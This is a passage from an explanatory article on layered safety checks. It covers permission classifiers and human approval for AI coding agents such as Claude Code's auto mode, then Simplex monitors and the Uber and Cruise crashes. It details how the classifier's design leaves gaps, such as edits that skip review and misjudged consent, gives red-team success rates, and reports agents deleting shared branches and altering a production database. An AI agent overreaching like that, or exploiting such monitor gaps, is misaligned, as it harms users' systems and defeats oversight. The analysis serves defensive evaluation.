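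OpenAI suggests requiring approval for cancellations, edits, commands and sensitive actions through outside tools, so approvals cover some tools that the tool checks don't. For cybersecurity work, it tells developers to block the action if the reviewer doesn't answer in time. That default suits payments, but it would block an emergency stop whenever the reviewer was late.

Tallam would require approval for every bank transfer an agent starts, because nobody can silently reverse an executed payment. Banks already work this way when one employee enters a transfer and another releases it. The method works only if a small share of actions need approval, since a reviewer who gets too many requests can't keep paying attention to them.

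Approval also makes the gap between check and use much longer. If the reviewer takes five minutes, there is a 39% chance that the balance in the earlier example has changed. The software should therefore rerun the quick rules on balance, payee and amount after the person approves, immediately before the money leaves.

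## Fast and slow permission checks in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users to approve almost every command and file change. Users approved 93% of these requests, according to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and over time they stopped paying close attention to them. Users could also turn the requests off, but then no check would stop a dangerous command.

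Agents do sometimes issue dangerous commands. Anthropic's incident log describes one that misread an instruction and deleted remote branches, which are shared copies of a team's work. Another tried to alter a production database, which live services depend on. Anthropic attributes both incidents to overeager agents taking initiative their users had not intended.

In March 2026, Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a language model, instead of the user, approves or blocks most of the risky actions. Each of these actions waits for the model's decision, whereas the default input checks in OpenAI's toolkit run in parallel with the agent.

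### Three tiers and two stages

Auto mode first sorts actions with fixed rules.

| Tier | Actions | Check before the action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | reading and searching files, and anything the user's own narrow rules allow | fixed rules only |
| 2 | creating and editing files inside the project folder | fixed rules only |
| 3 | everything else, such as shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project | a language model, the classifier |

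The classifier works in two stages. The first is a fast filter. The model is instructed to err on the side of blocking and generates a single token, yes or no. If the filter doesn't flag the action, the action goes ahead. If it does, the model reasons step by step about the same information before deciding. Only the final instruction differs between the stages, so the second can reuse most of the computation from the first.

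In Anthropic's test the filter flagged 8.5% of ordinary calls, so few actions have to wait for the reasoning. If the filter takes 0.3 seconds and the reasoning 3 seconds, which are illustrative figures, the average check takes

$$0.3 + 0.085 \times 3 \approx 0.56 \text{ s}$$

A classifier that reasoned about every action would take 3 seconds each time.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. The agent's explanations therefore can't influence the classifier's decision, and hostile text in a file can't reach it directly. In Anthropic's tests, adding the explanations and tool results made the classifier worse at detecting overreach. But without them, if the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the job's number or made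 it up.

Cursor, a rival coding tool, made the opposite choice and lets its classifier open files before deciding. Gomes and McPeak explain in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that this is because a command that runs a program can be safe or unsafe depending on the program's contents. They also found that models with less reasoning were not always faster, because a model that could not easily interpret a command could use more tokens and still give a worse answer. Cursor settled on one small model with enough reasoning to reach a clear decision, and it blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews.

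When Claude Code's classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. A person has to step in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in one session.

### Why reversible edits skip the classifier

Anthropic lets the agent edit project files without a classifier call because such edits are "reviewable via version control". Programmers usually keep a project under version control, which stores earlier versions of its files and shows what changed. If the agent breaks a file, somebody can find the change and restore the old version, so review after the edit replaces the classifier's check before it.

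At the illustrative times above, checking 200 edits would take less than two minutes. Skipping the check saves little time, so it makes sense only if a bad edit does little harm. That requires a stored earlier version, a person who actually reviews the changes, and no serious effect before the review.

If the agent overwrites work that hasn't been saved to version control, that work can't be restored. Anthropic has since addressed part of this problem. Claude Code now checks for unsaved work before running a command that would discard it, and passes the result to the classifier.

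Other edits take effect before anyone reviews them. A start-up file, for instance, runs whenever the user opens a terminal, and restoring the file later doesn't undo what it did. Anthropic's current documentation, *Permission modes*, therefore lists protected files and folders, including start-up files, the version-control folder and most of Claude Code's own settings. Edits to these go to the classifier even inside the project.

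A project file can also control something outside the project. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li et al., 2026) tested auto mode on 128 maintenance requests, such as cancelling old computing jobs. Some of the live records were stored as project files. Of the 253 actions that changed something, 93 (36.8%) were file edits that skipped the classifier, and 51 of those went beyond what the user had authorised. If a real system worked this way, restoring the file would not bring back the results of a job that had already stopped.

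An agent can leak only what it has read, and a leak can't be undone, so reading a file carries risk even though it changes nothing. The classifier checks the later step of sending data out. Anthropic has also added a prompt that appears the first time the agent reads a file outside its working folders.

OpenAI's coding agent Codex decides which actions can skip checks mainly by whether they stay inside a sandbox. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe a sandbox that limits which files the agent can change and blocks network access. In their example of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stay inside the sandbox and run without review. A reasoning model reviews the other 720 and rejects 7. The sandbox protects everything outside it, even from irreversible edits, but the agent can still damage the files inside. Claude Code also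 has a sandbox, which users can combine with auto mode.

### False alarms fall, misses rise

Anthropic tested the filter alone and then both stages together on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, 52 real cases in which the agent had overreached, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

| | False alarms, 10,000 real calls | Misses, 52 real overreaching actions | Misses, 1,000 synthetic leaks |
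|---|---|---|---|
| Filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter and reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but makes misses two to three times as common. Misses increase because the reasoning stage examines only actions that the filter has already flagged, so it can release an action but never block one that the filter let through.

Let *m* be the share of dangerous actions that the filter misses, and *r* the share of flagged dangerous actions that the reasoning stage releases. The total miss rate is

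$$M = m + (1-m)\,r$$

which can never be lower than *m*. For the real cases,

$$r = \frac{M-m}{1-m} = \frac{0.17-0.066}{1-0.066} \approx 0.11$$

The reasoning stage therefore released about 11% of the dangerous actions and 4% of the synthetic leaks it examined. Even a perfect reasoning stage would not catch the 6.6% of dangerous actions that the filter misses. If either stage could block an action on its own, misses would stay at or below 6.6%, but at least 8.5% of harmless actions would be blocked.

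Suppose ten of every 10,000 actions are dangerous.

| | False alarms | Dangerous actions let through |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 0 | 10 |
| Filter alone | 849 | 0.7 |
| Filter and reasoning | 40 | 1.7 |

The reasoning stage prevents about 809 false alarms and lets through one more dangerous action. If each false alarm takes 30 seconds to handle, that saves nearly seven hours. The time saved is worth the risk if the extra action deletes a temporary file, but not if it deletes a customer database.

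These miss rates are uncertain because they come from only 52 cases. A miss rate of 17% corresponds to nine cases, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The estimate of *r* is based on only five or six cases. The filter's 6.6% doesn't correspond to a whole number of cases, so Anthropic may have averaged several runs. The sample also leaves out overreach that nobody noticed, because it comes from sessions in which an employee refused an action or somebody flagged it afterwards.

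### Reasoning that finds consent too easily

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. In one case, it treated a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. It also sometimes treated one earlier approval as permission for similar actions.

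A filter that answers in one token can't build such a case for approval, which may be why it misses fewer dangerous actions. But Anthropic had also told the filter to err on the side of blocking, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of reasoning from that of the instruction. Anthropic tried to fix the problem by rewording the classifier's instructions, but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

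A later change bars the classifier from approving some of the most harmful actions, such as data leaks, even if the user asks for them. Users who want to run such an action must leave auto mode or run the command by hand. The change lets the check depend on the stakes of an action, which Tri-Spirit's router could not take into account.

### Approval as a reflex

Human approval is the slowest layer of this system and, in principle, the most thorough. But a person who clicks "approve" whenever a box appears is responding to a trigger with a fixed action, much as a reflex layer does.

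Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study of this with 1,053 paid professional testers. They worked on a coding task in a staged environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request. Anthropic reports how many of these commands the testers and auto mode blocked, and how often the two disagreed. The other figures in the table are calculated from these by subtraction.

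| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands and auto mode caught 89%. Requiring both to approve each command would have caught only six more than auto mode alone, or 89.6% in total. The testers blocked 5% of the commands that auto mode missed, so they did worst on the commands where a second opinion would have been most useful.

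Approval fatigue explains part of this result. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. Even early on, though, testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands. They may have brought a habit of approving requests from their ordinary work, or cared less about a codebase that wasn't theirs.

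In everyday use, people reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents but only 3% of its requests to take a single action. This gap suggests that users pay more attention to decisions that are rare and affect a whole task. The gap is weaker evidence of fatigue than the decline over a session, because most single commands are harmless and people may reject a harmless plan if they prefer another approach.

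By Anthropic's count, 62% of users had also avoided permission requests, either by using the mode without permission checks or by telling Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands. A standing permission resembles a compiled habit, because one past decision covers future commands that nobody has examined. Auto mode suspends the broadest of these permissions and sends the commands they covered to the classifier.

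Users can supervise an agent without approving each action. An earlier Anthropic study found that new users let Claude Code run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users did so more often, but also interrupted the agent more often during complex tasks. They had moved from an inline check, made before an action runs, to a concurrent one, made while the agent works. A concurrent check may suit software that is easy to repair, but an interruption can come too late to prevent a database from being deleted.

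A person who sees only blocked actions can't reduce the miss rate either, for the same reason that the reasoning stage can't. If every blocked action went to people as inattentive as the testers, they would approve 86.4% of the dangerous ones, and the total miss rate would be

$$0.17 + 0.83 \times 0.864 \approx 0.89$$

People would probably take more care over a command if they knew the classifier had already blocked it. Still, the risk of careless approval is a reason to send the block back to the agent first, besides sparing the user an interruption.

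### From preview to default

Auto mode began as a research preview for Team plan customers, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic started making it the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. By 12 November, it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Automated scripts still start in Manual mode, as do sessions in organisations configured for American health-privacy law.

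*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Claude runs nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. An engineer at the self-driving company Nuro left an agent running from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and found three proposed code changes when it finished.

Anthropic also compared the two modes in real use, using sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10, where 7 means damage such as deleting rows from a production database. Harm rated 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

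The comparison supports auto mode, but it covers only flagged sessions. Suppose the safety system flags 10 of every 1,000 manual sessions and 30 of every 1,000 auto mode sessions. The harmful sessions per 1,000 would then be

$$10 \times 0.063 = 0.63 \quad \text{and} \quad 30 \times 0.024 = 0.72$$

so auto mode would do slightly worse overall. Anthropic does not publish the real flagging rates. People also chose their own mode at the time, and those who kept manual approval may have done riskier work. On the other hand, an auto mode session probably contains more actions, so a comparison per action could favour it more strongly.

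The experiment with testers avoids these problems because both checks judged the same commands. However, Anthropic designed it and has a commercial interest in the result, and the dangerous commands were obvious ones in a staged environment. Anthropic also reports no false-alarm rate for the testers or auto mode. This matters because a check that blocked everything would have caught every dangerous command. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constant approval requests, but points out that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands and asks for more independent confirmation that it resists attacks.

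### Miss rates in other tests

Auto mode's miss rate depends heavily on what kind of danger a test contains.

| Dangerous actions | Source | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data leaks, March | Anthropic | 5.7% |
| Synthetic attacks, after improvements, August | Apollo Research, for Anthropic | 7% |
| Clearly dangerous commands, August | Anthropic | 11% |
| Real overreaching actions, March | Anthropic | 17% |
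| Actions beyond an ambiguous request, April | Ji and colleagues | 81% |

The 81% includes the file edits that skipped the classifier. Ji and colleagues found that, of the actions it examined, the classifier missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones. Auto mode raised the number of tasks the agent completed safely only from 38 to 42 out of 128.

Ji and colleagues made the test difficult by using permitted and forbidden targets that are easy to confuse, such as two jobs whose names differ by a few characters. A classifier that can't read tool results has little chance of telling whose job is whose. The test used one agent model, simulated tools and a language model as judge, though a person agreed with the judge on 44 of 50 sampled actions. It shows how poorly the classifier can perform when whether an action is safe depends on exactly what the user authorised, but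 it doesn't estimate the miss rate in ordinary use.

The results against deliberate attacks vary even more. Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, found a miss rate of 12%, which fell to 7% after Anthropic gave the classifier more information about its surroundings. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic also commissioned, reported no successes in 720 attempts against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But even without permission checks, attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded 0.09% of the time on average, or less than once in 720 attempts. Auto mode had almost no successful attacks to stop, so the result is little evidence of how well the classifier works.

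The same test is more informative about OpenAI's reviewer, which reduced successful attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%. OpenAI released a newer version shortly before Anthropic published these figures.

Later in August, Rehberger reported success rates of 60 to 80% against auto mode, although on samples as small as five runs. In *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, Crosley concludes from this work that developers should rely on operating-system isolation and network access limits for protection, rather than the classifier.

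Since March, Anthropic has also changed the classifier's default model from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5, so the older figures may not describe the current version. Anthropic still warns in its documentation that auto mode "does not guarantee safety".

### Keeping people for the rare cases

Anthropic still advises users to review Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, although human reviewers in one study missed more than 86% of dangerous commands. The advice can work only if the person reads the request. Someone who knows the system and would have to repair it has more reason to do so than a paid tester. Auto mode also handles routine actions, which leaves fewer requests to review.

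Developers can set this up without leaving auto mode, by adding rules that make Claude Code ask a person before it runs chosen commands, such as those that publish code. Claude Code does something similar by default for a command it recognises as deleting a critical folder, such as the user's home folder. In a terminal session, it asks a person and shows a two-minute countdown. If nobody responds, it denies the command and the agent continues with other work. Claude Code does not use the classifier to decide on these deletions unless the user changes this default.

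Some customers Vorwerck interviewed divide their attention in much the same way. A cloud engineer at the payroll company Gusto uses auto mode for most work but checks each tool call by hand when the agent touches production systems. An engineering manager at Garner Health, a healthcare company, configured auto mode not to approve emails or chat messages to other people. Engineers at Nuro block the most dangerous commands outright, including recursive deletes, which remove a folder and everything in it.

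## Fast safety systems in self-driving cars

In many assistants, the fast layer acts and a slower one is supposed to catch its mistakes. Control engineers have long done the reverse, letting a complicated system do the work while a small, fast one stops it if it gets too close to danger. Self-driving cars need a fast safety system like this because they keep moving while a slower system computes what to do. Engineers had deliberately delayed the car's emergency response in a 2018 accident, while in a 2023 accident an automatic response began at once but was based on a wrong assumption.

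### The Simplex architecture

The computer scientist Lui Sha described the idea in a 2001 paper called *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008), whose dissertation Sha supervised, explains that the design, Simplex, combines two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. It has three parts:

- The complex controller normally runs the machine. It performs well, but nobody can prove that it will always behave.
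- The simple controller performs less well, but engineers have verified that it keeps the machine safe.
- The monitor measures the machine's state again and again. When the machine nears the edge of the region in which the simple controller can still save it, the monitor hands over control.

In a car, the complex controller might be a neural network that steers through traffic, and the simple one might be a rule that applies the brakes. The monitor needs the car's speed and the distance to whatever is ahead, but it doesn't need to know how the network chose its action.

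Sha's sorting example shows that the complex part of a system needs little trust. A new program sorts a list, and a short check tests whether the list is complete and in order. If the list fails the check, a slow but proven program sorts it again. The result is correct however the first sort was done, even by hand.

Sha also argued about where to spend effort. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a slide summary of the paper, Foo notes that dividing the work among several versions of a program can make a system either more or less reliable. The decisive factor is a simple core that protects the critical functions. As an invented example, suppose a program's failure rate is proportional to its complexity divided by the effort its developers put in, and failures are independent.

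| Use of the same total effort | Missions that fail |
|---|---|
| One complex program | 9.5% |
| Three complex programs that vote, each with a third of the effort | 16.7% |
| One complex program with 90% of the effort, and a core with 10% of the effort and 1% of the complexity | 0.1% |
| The same pair, with a monitor that misses 2% of failures | 0.3% |

The calculation uses the standard formula for reliability over time *t*, e<sup>−λ*t*</sup>, which also appears in the lecture slides *Simplicity to Control Complexity*. In the last row, a monitor that works 98% of the time triples the failures, so most of the remaining risk comes from the monitor.

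A wrongly sorted list does no harm until somebody uses it. A wrong steering command takes effect immediately, so a guarantee for a moving machine depends on more conditions:

1. The monitor must be correct. It must never take a dangerous state for a safe one, so its sensors have to detect the danger too.
2. The state must be recoverable. When the monitor switches, the simple controller must still be able to keep the machine safe.
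3. The switching time must have a known upper limit, and the monitor must allow for whatever the complex controller could do in that time.

### Stopping distance

For a car that approaches a stationary obstacle, the last two conditions come down to a distance. A car with speed *v* that starts to brake after a delay *t*, and then slows at a rate *a*, travels

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

before it stops. At 20 m/s (72 km/h) and a braking rate of 8 m/s², the braking itself takes 25 m. The delay determines the rest.

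| Delay | Total stopping distance | Result if an obstacle is 40 m ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 27 m | stops 13 m short |
| 0.5 s | 35 m | stops 5 m short |
| 1 s | 45 m | hits it at 9 m/s |
| 2 s | 65 m | hits it at 20 m/s |

With a two-second delay, the car reaches the obstacle just as the brakes come on, so even a perfect decision makes no difference.

A Simplex monitor has to be more pessimistic, because the complex controller might accelerate during the delay. If it can accelerate at a rate *b*, the monitor must switch while the distance is still at least

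$$d = vt + \tfrac{1}{2}bt^2 + \frac{(v+bt)^2}{2a}$$

With *b* = 3 m/s², this distance is 27.8 m for a delay of 0.1 s and 88 m for a delay of 2 s. The slow monitor would have to brake for anything in its path within 88 m to keep its guarantee, which would make the car almost useless in a city. A slow monitor therefore either misses dangers or raises far too many false alarms.

### Tempe, 2018: braking on hold

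On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo SUV with Uber's driving system and an operator in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated the crash and described the sequence of events in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

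| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 s | the radar detects the pedestrian, and the system classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 s | the classification changes repeatedly between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" |
| 1.2 s | the system recognises an emergency and suppresses braking |
| 0.2 s | suppression ends, an alarm sounds and the system plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 s | the operator takes the steering wheel |
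| 0 s | the car hits the pedestrian at 39 mph (63 km/h) |

Each time the system reclassified the pedestrian, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing. It also had no category for people who cross outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them.

Uber's engineers worried that the system would brake violently for emergencies that did not exist. They therefore designed it to take no action for one second when avoiding a collision required braking harder or more abruptly than set limits. This gave the system time to recheck the hazard or the operator time to take over, but the system did not warn the operator when the second began. Afterwards, it would brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision, not just to reduce the severity of the impact.

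The recorded speeds imply that the car was about 22 m from the pedestrian when suppression began and less than 4 m away when it ended. Police estimated that the car could slow at about 9 m/s² on that road, which means it needed about 21 m to stop from 43 mph. Immediate full braking might have narrowly prevented the collision, but with a brake lag of 0.2 seconds the car would have hit her at roughly 14 mph.

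But removing the one-second delay alone would have achieved little. To make the ride smoother, Uber had imposed both the delay and a limit of 5 m/s³ on how quickly braking could build up. At that rate, the system needed 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum braking of 7 m/s². Within those limits, the car would still have hit the pedestrian at about 35 mph.

The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brake module had no way to rank commands from both. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. The factory system avoided the collision in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors and had an obvious interest in the result, but Thatcham Research, a British centre, recreated the situation on a test track with a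 dummy, and the factory system again avoided the collision or greatly reduced the speed.

The factory system was closer to a Simplex monitor than Uber's emergency logic was, because it had its own radar and camera, while Uber's logic relied on the same classifications that had been wrong for four seconds. Without the factory system, the last protection was the human operator, who reacts much more slowly than a braking system and was looking down at the centre console, where she had put her phone. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors.

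Uber later removed the suppression, let braking build up four times as fast and kept Volvo's system switched on. Uber and Volvo changed the radar frequencies and decided which system's command takes priority. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, where the car needs less distance to stop and unnecessary braking does less harm.

### San Francisco, 2023: an automatic pullover

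On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her too, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath. Cruise commissioned an investigation and filed the report with a Californian regulator, including a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent (Cruise, 2024). In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, the safety engineer Koopman (2024) reconstructs the events from these documents and criticises the car's design.

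The sources differ on whether the taxi could have avoided the first impact. Exponent wrote in its summary that the collision may have been unavoidable. Koopman notes that, according to the same analysis, braking as soon as the pedestrian entered the taxi's lane would have prevented any contact. She was then 6.6 m away and the taxi was travelling at 8.2 m/s. Braking at 8 m/s² would take 4.2 m, leaving about 0.28 seconds for the system to react and the brakes to respond. The collision was therefore avoidable in principle, but only with a very fast reflex, and the taxi took about 0.5 seconds to send its braking command.

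The taxi came to a stop 1.78 seconds after the impact and moved off again 0.05 seconds later. Its software was designed to keep it in place after a frontal collision with a person, and to pull it over out of traffic after some less severe ones. Just before the impact, the sensors that located the pedestrian could detect only her raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. The software therefore classified the collision as a side impact and began to pull the taxi over. A map error contributed, because the taxi was already in the outermost lane but the map had the lane's edge in the wrong place.

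The taxi dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet (6 m) at up to 7.7 mph. Her legs were visible to one of the cameras throughout, but the system never recognised them as part of a person. The taxi stopped because of a much cruder measurement, which showed that one wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, and the system treated this as a fault. Without this, Koopman notes, the taxi might have continued for up to 100 feet.

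Remote staff connected to the taxi within five seconds of the impact, but the taxi was already pulling over. If it had waited a few seconds longer, someone could have looked at the video before it moved. Koopman argues that such a wait is justified after any collision, even if the car blocks traffic. Cruise had faced strong criticism for stranded taxis blocking traffic, which may have influenced the design.

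Engineers call the goal of such a manoeuvre a "minimal risk condition", but the term means only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, not necessarily the lowest possible risk. A pullover is far from Sha's idea of a simple controller because, unlike staying put, it is safe only if the software can correctly detect where the lane ends, which space is free and whether anyone is under the car.

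According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could occur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise's cars had driven just over five million miles, so ordinary driving would probably not have revealed the fault in time. The recall covered 950 driverless systems. Cruise developed a software update that it said would have kept the taxi where it was. By the time of the report, it had installed the update in its supervised test cars and planned to install it in the driverless fleet before returning those cars to service.

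Stopping can also be dangerous. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2022) describes an accident in which a safety feature called the "reflexive planner" made a driverless taxi brake hard in the middle of a left turn. The planner had predicted that an oncoming car in a right-turn lane would turn across the taxi's path. The car went straight instead and hit the stationary taxi from the side. Cruise counted one such accident in more than 123,000 driverless left turns and maintained that braking was the less risky option given the information the planner had.

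Whether a reflex should act immediately or wait depends on the latency budget, the time available to respond. In the Tempe accident, the car had 1.2 seconds to prevent a death, so waiting for certainty was the worst choice. In the San Francisco accident, the taxi had already stopped and didn't need to move within the next few seconds, so its reflex could have waited.

### Waymo's fast and slow components

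Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, explains its design in terms of fast and slow thinking. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a fast component that combines camera, lidar and radar data to locate objects, and a slow one, a vision-language model trained with Google's Gemini, that interprets unusual scenes. If a vehicle is on fire ahead and the lane beside it is clear, the fast component finds room to pass, while the slow one can suggest turning round. A third component uses both outputs to predict what other road users will do and propose a path for the car.

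The language model only gives hints, so the car can keep driving if one arrives late, much as Brooks's robots did when a higher level was slow. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls such models "too slow for real-time control" and says they judge space poorly.

A separate validation layer in the car then checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws. Waymo calls it a "hard backstop" for paths that break a limit or risk a collision. The company uses it because even the best models still hallucinate, its head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026).

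Waymo's design resembles Simplex, but its validation layer is itself based on AI and uses techniques such as reinforcement learning, so it is probably too complicated to verify in the way Sha had in mind. The layer also may not be fully independent, because according to the 2025 description, the model that proposes the path also produces signals for validating it. If the model and the validator relied on the same mistaken view of a pedestrian, the validator could approve a dangerous path, as Uber's emergency logic in effect did for several seconds.

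Waymo doesn't explain in either post what the car does after the validator rejects a path, how long the check takes or how often it errs. It reports less than a tenth as many crashes with serious injuries as human drivers. That is strong evidence for the system as a whole, but it can't show how much the validation layer contributes.

### Safe stops for emails and payments

*A MARL Centered Reference Architecture for Large Language Model Augmentation* (Bahrpeyma and Reichelt, 2026) proposes a similar arrangement for factories, with language models for interpretation and slower planning, specially trained controllers for quick coordination, and a separate layer with its own safety assurance for carrying out the commands. An assistant that handles emails and payments could use the same principle, with a language model as the complex controller and fixed rules as the monitor.

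An AI assistant can leave an email unsent while a check runs, whereas a car uses up stopping distance while it waits. When Claude Code's fast filter flags a command, the command waits while a model reasons about it. Uber's suppression was also a second check after a fast alarm, with the same aim of avoiding false alarms, but the car kept driving at about 40 mph during the check. A designer who adds a second check should therefore keep the action on hold until the check ends.

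Specifying what the monitor should protect is harder. A car can measure its speed and its distance to an obstacle and calculate whether it can still stop. An AI assistant can't directly measure whether a colleague should see an attachment, so a rule can only test a substitute, such as whether the recipient works for the same company.

The second difficulty is finding a safe fallback. Braking is usually a reasonable default for a car, despite accidents like the one in the left turn, but many office tasks can be stopped safely only before the assistant acts, or not at all.

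| Task | Stop before it starts | Stop halfway | Stop after it is done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close a garage door | leave it open | reverse the motor | open it again |
| Send an email | keep the draft | not possible | a correction at best |
| Pay a bill | hold the payment, at the risk of a late fee | cancel it, if the bank still can | ask for the money back |
| Move a flight to another day | keep the old ticket | depends on the order of the steps | pay to change it again |

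Holding an action is not always safe either. A late electricity payment may only incur a fee, but a missed insurance payment may leave a house uninsured. An assistant that does nothing when in doubt therefore needs a deadline and a person who will answer before it, much as Cruise's taxi needed its remote staff.

When a task has no safe stopping point partway through, a designer can sometimes create one by changing the order of the steps. For example, an assistant changing a flight can book the new one before cancelling the old one, so that the traveller has a valid ticket at every step. This is the software equivalent of staying in the recoverable region. If the assistant cancels first and then can't book the new flight, the traveller has no ticket. Booking first means the traveller briefly pays for two flights, so the assistant should check whether the old ticket is refundable before it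 books anything.
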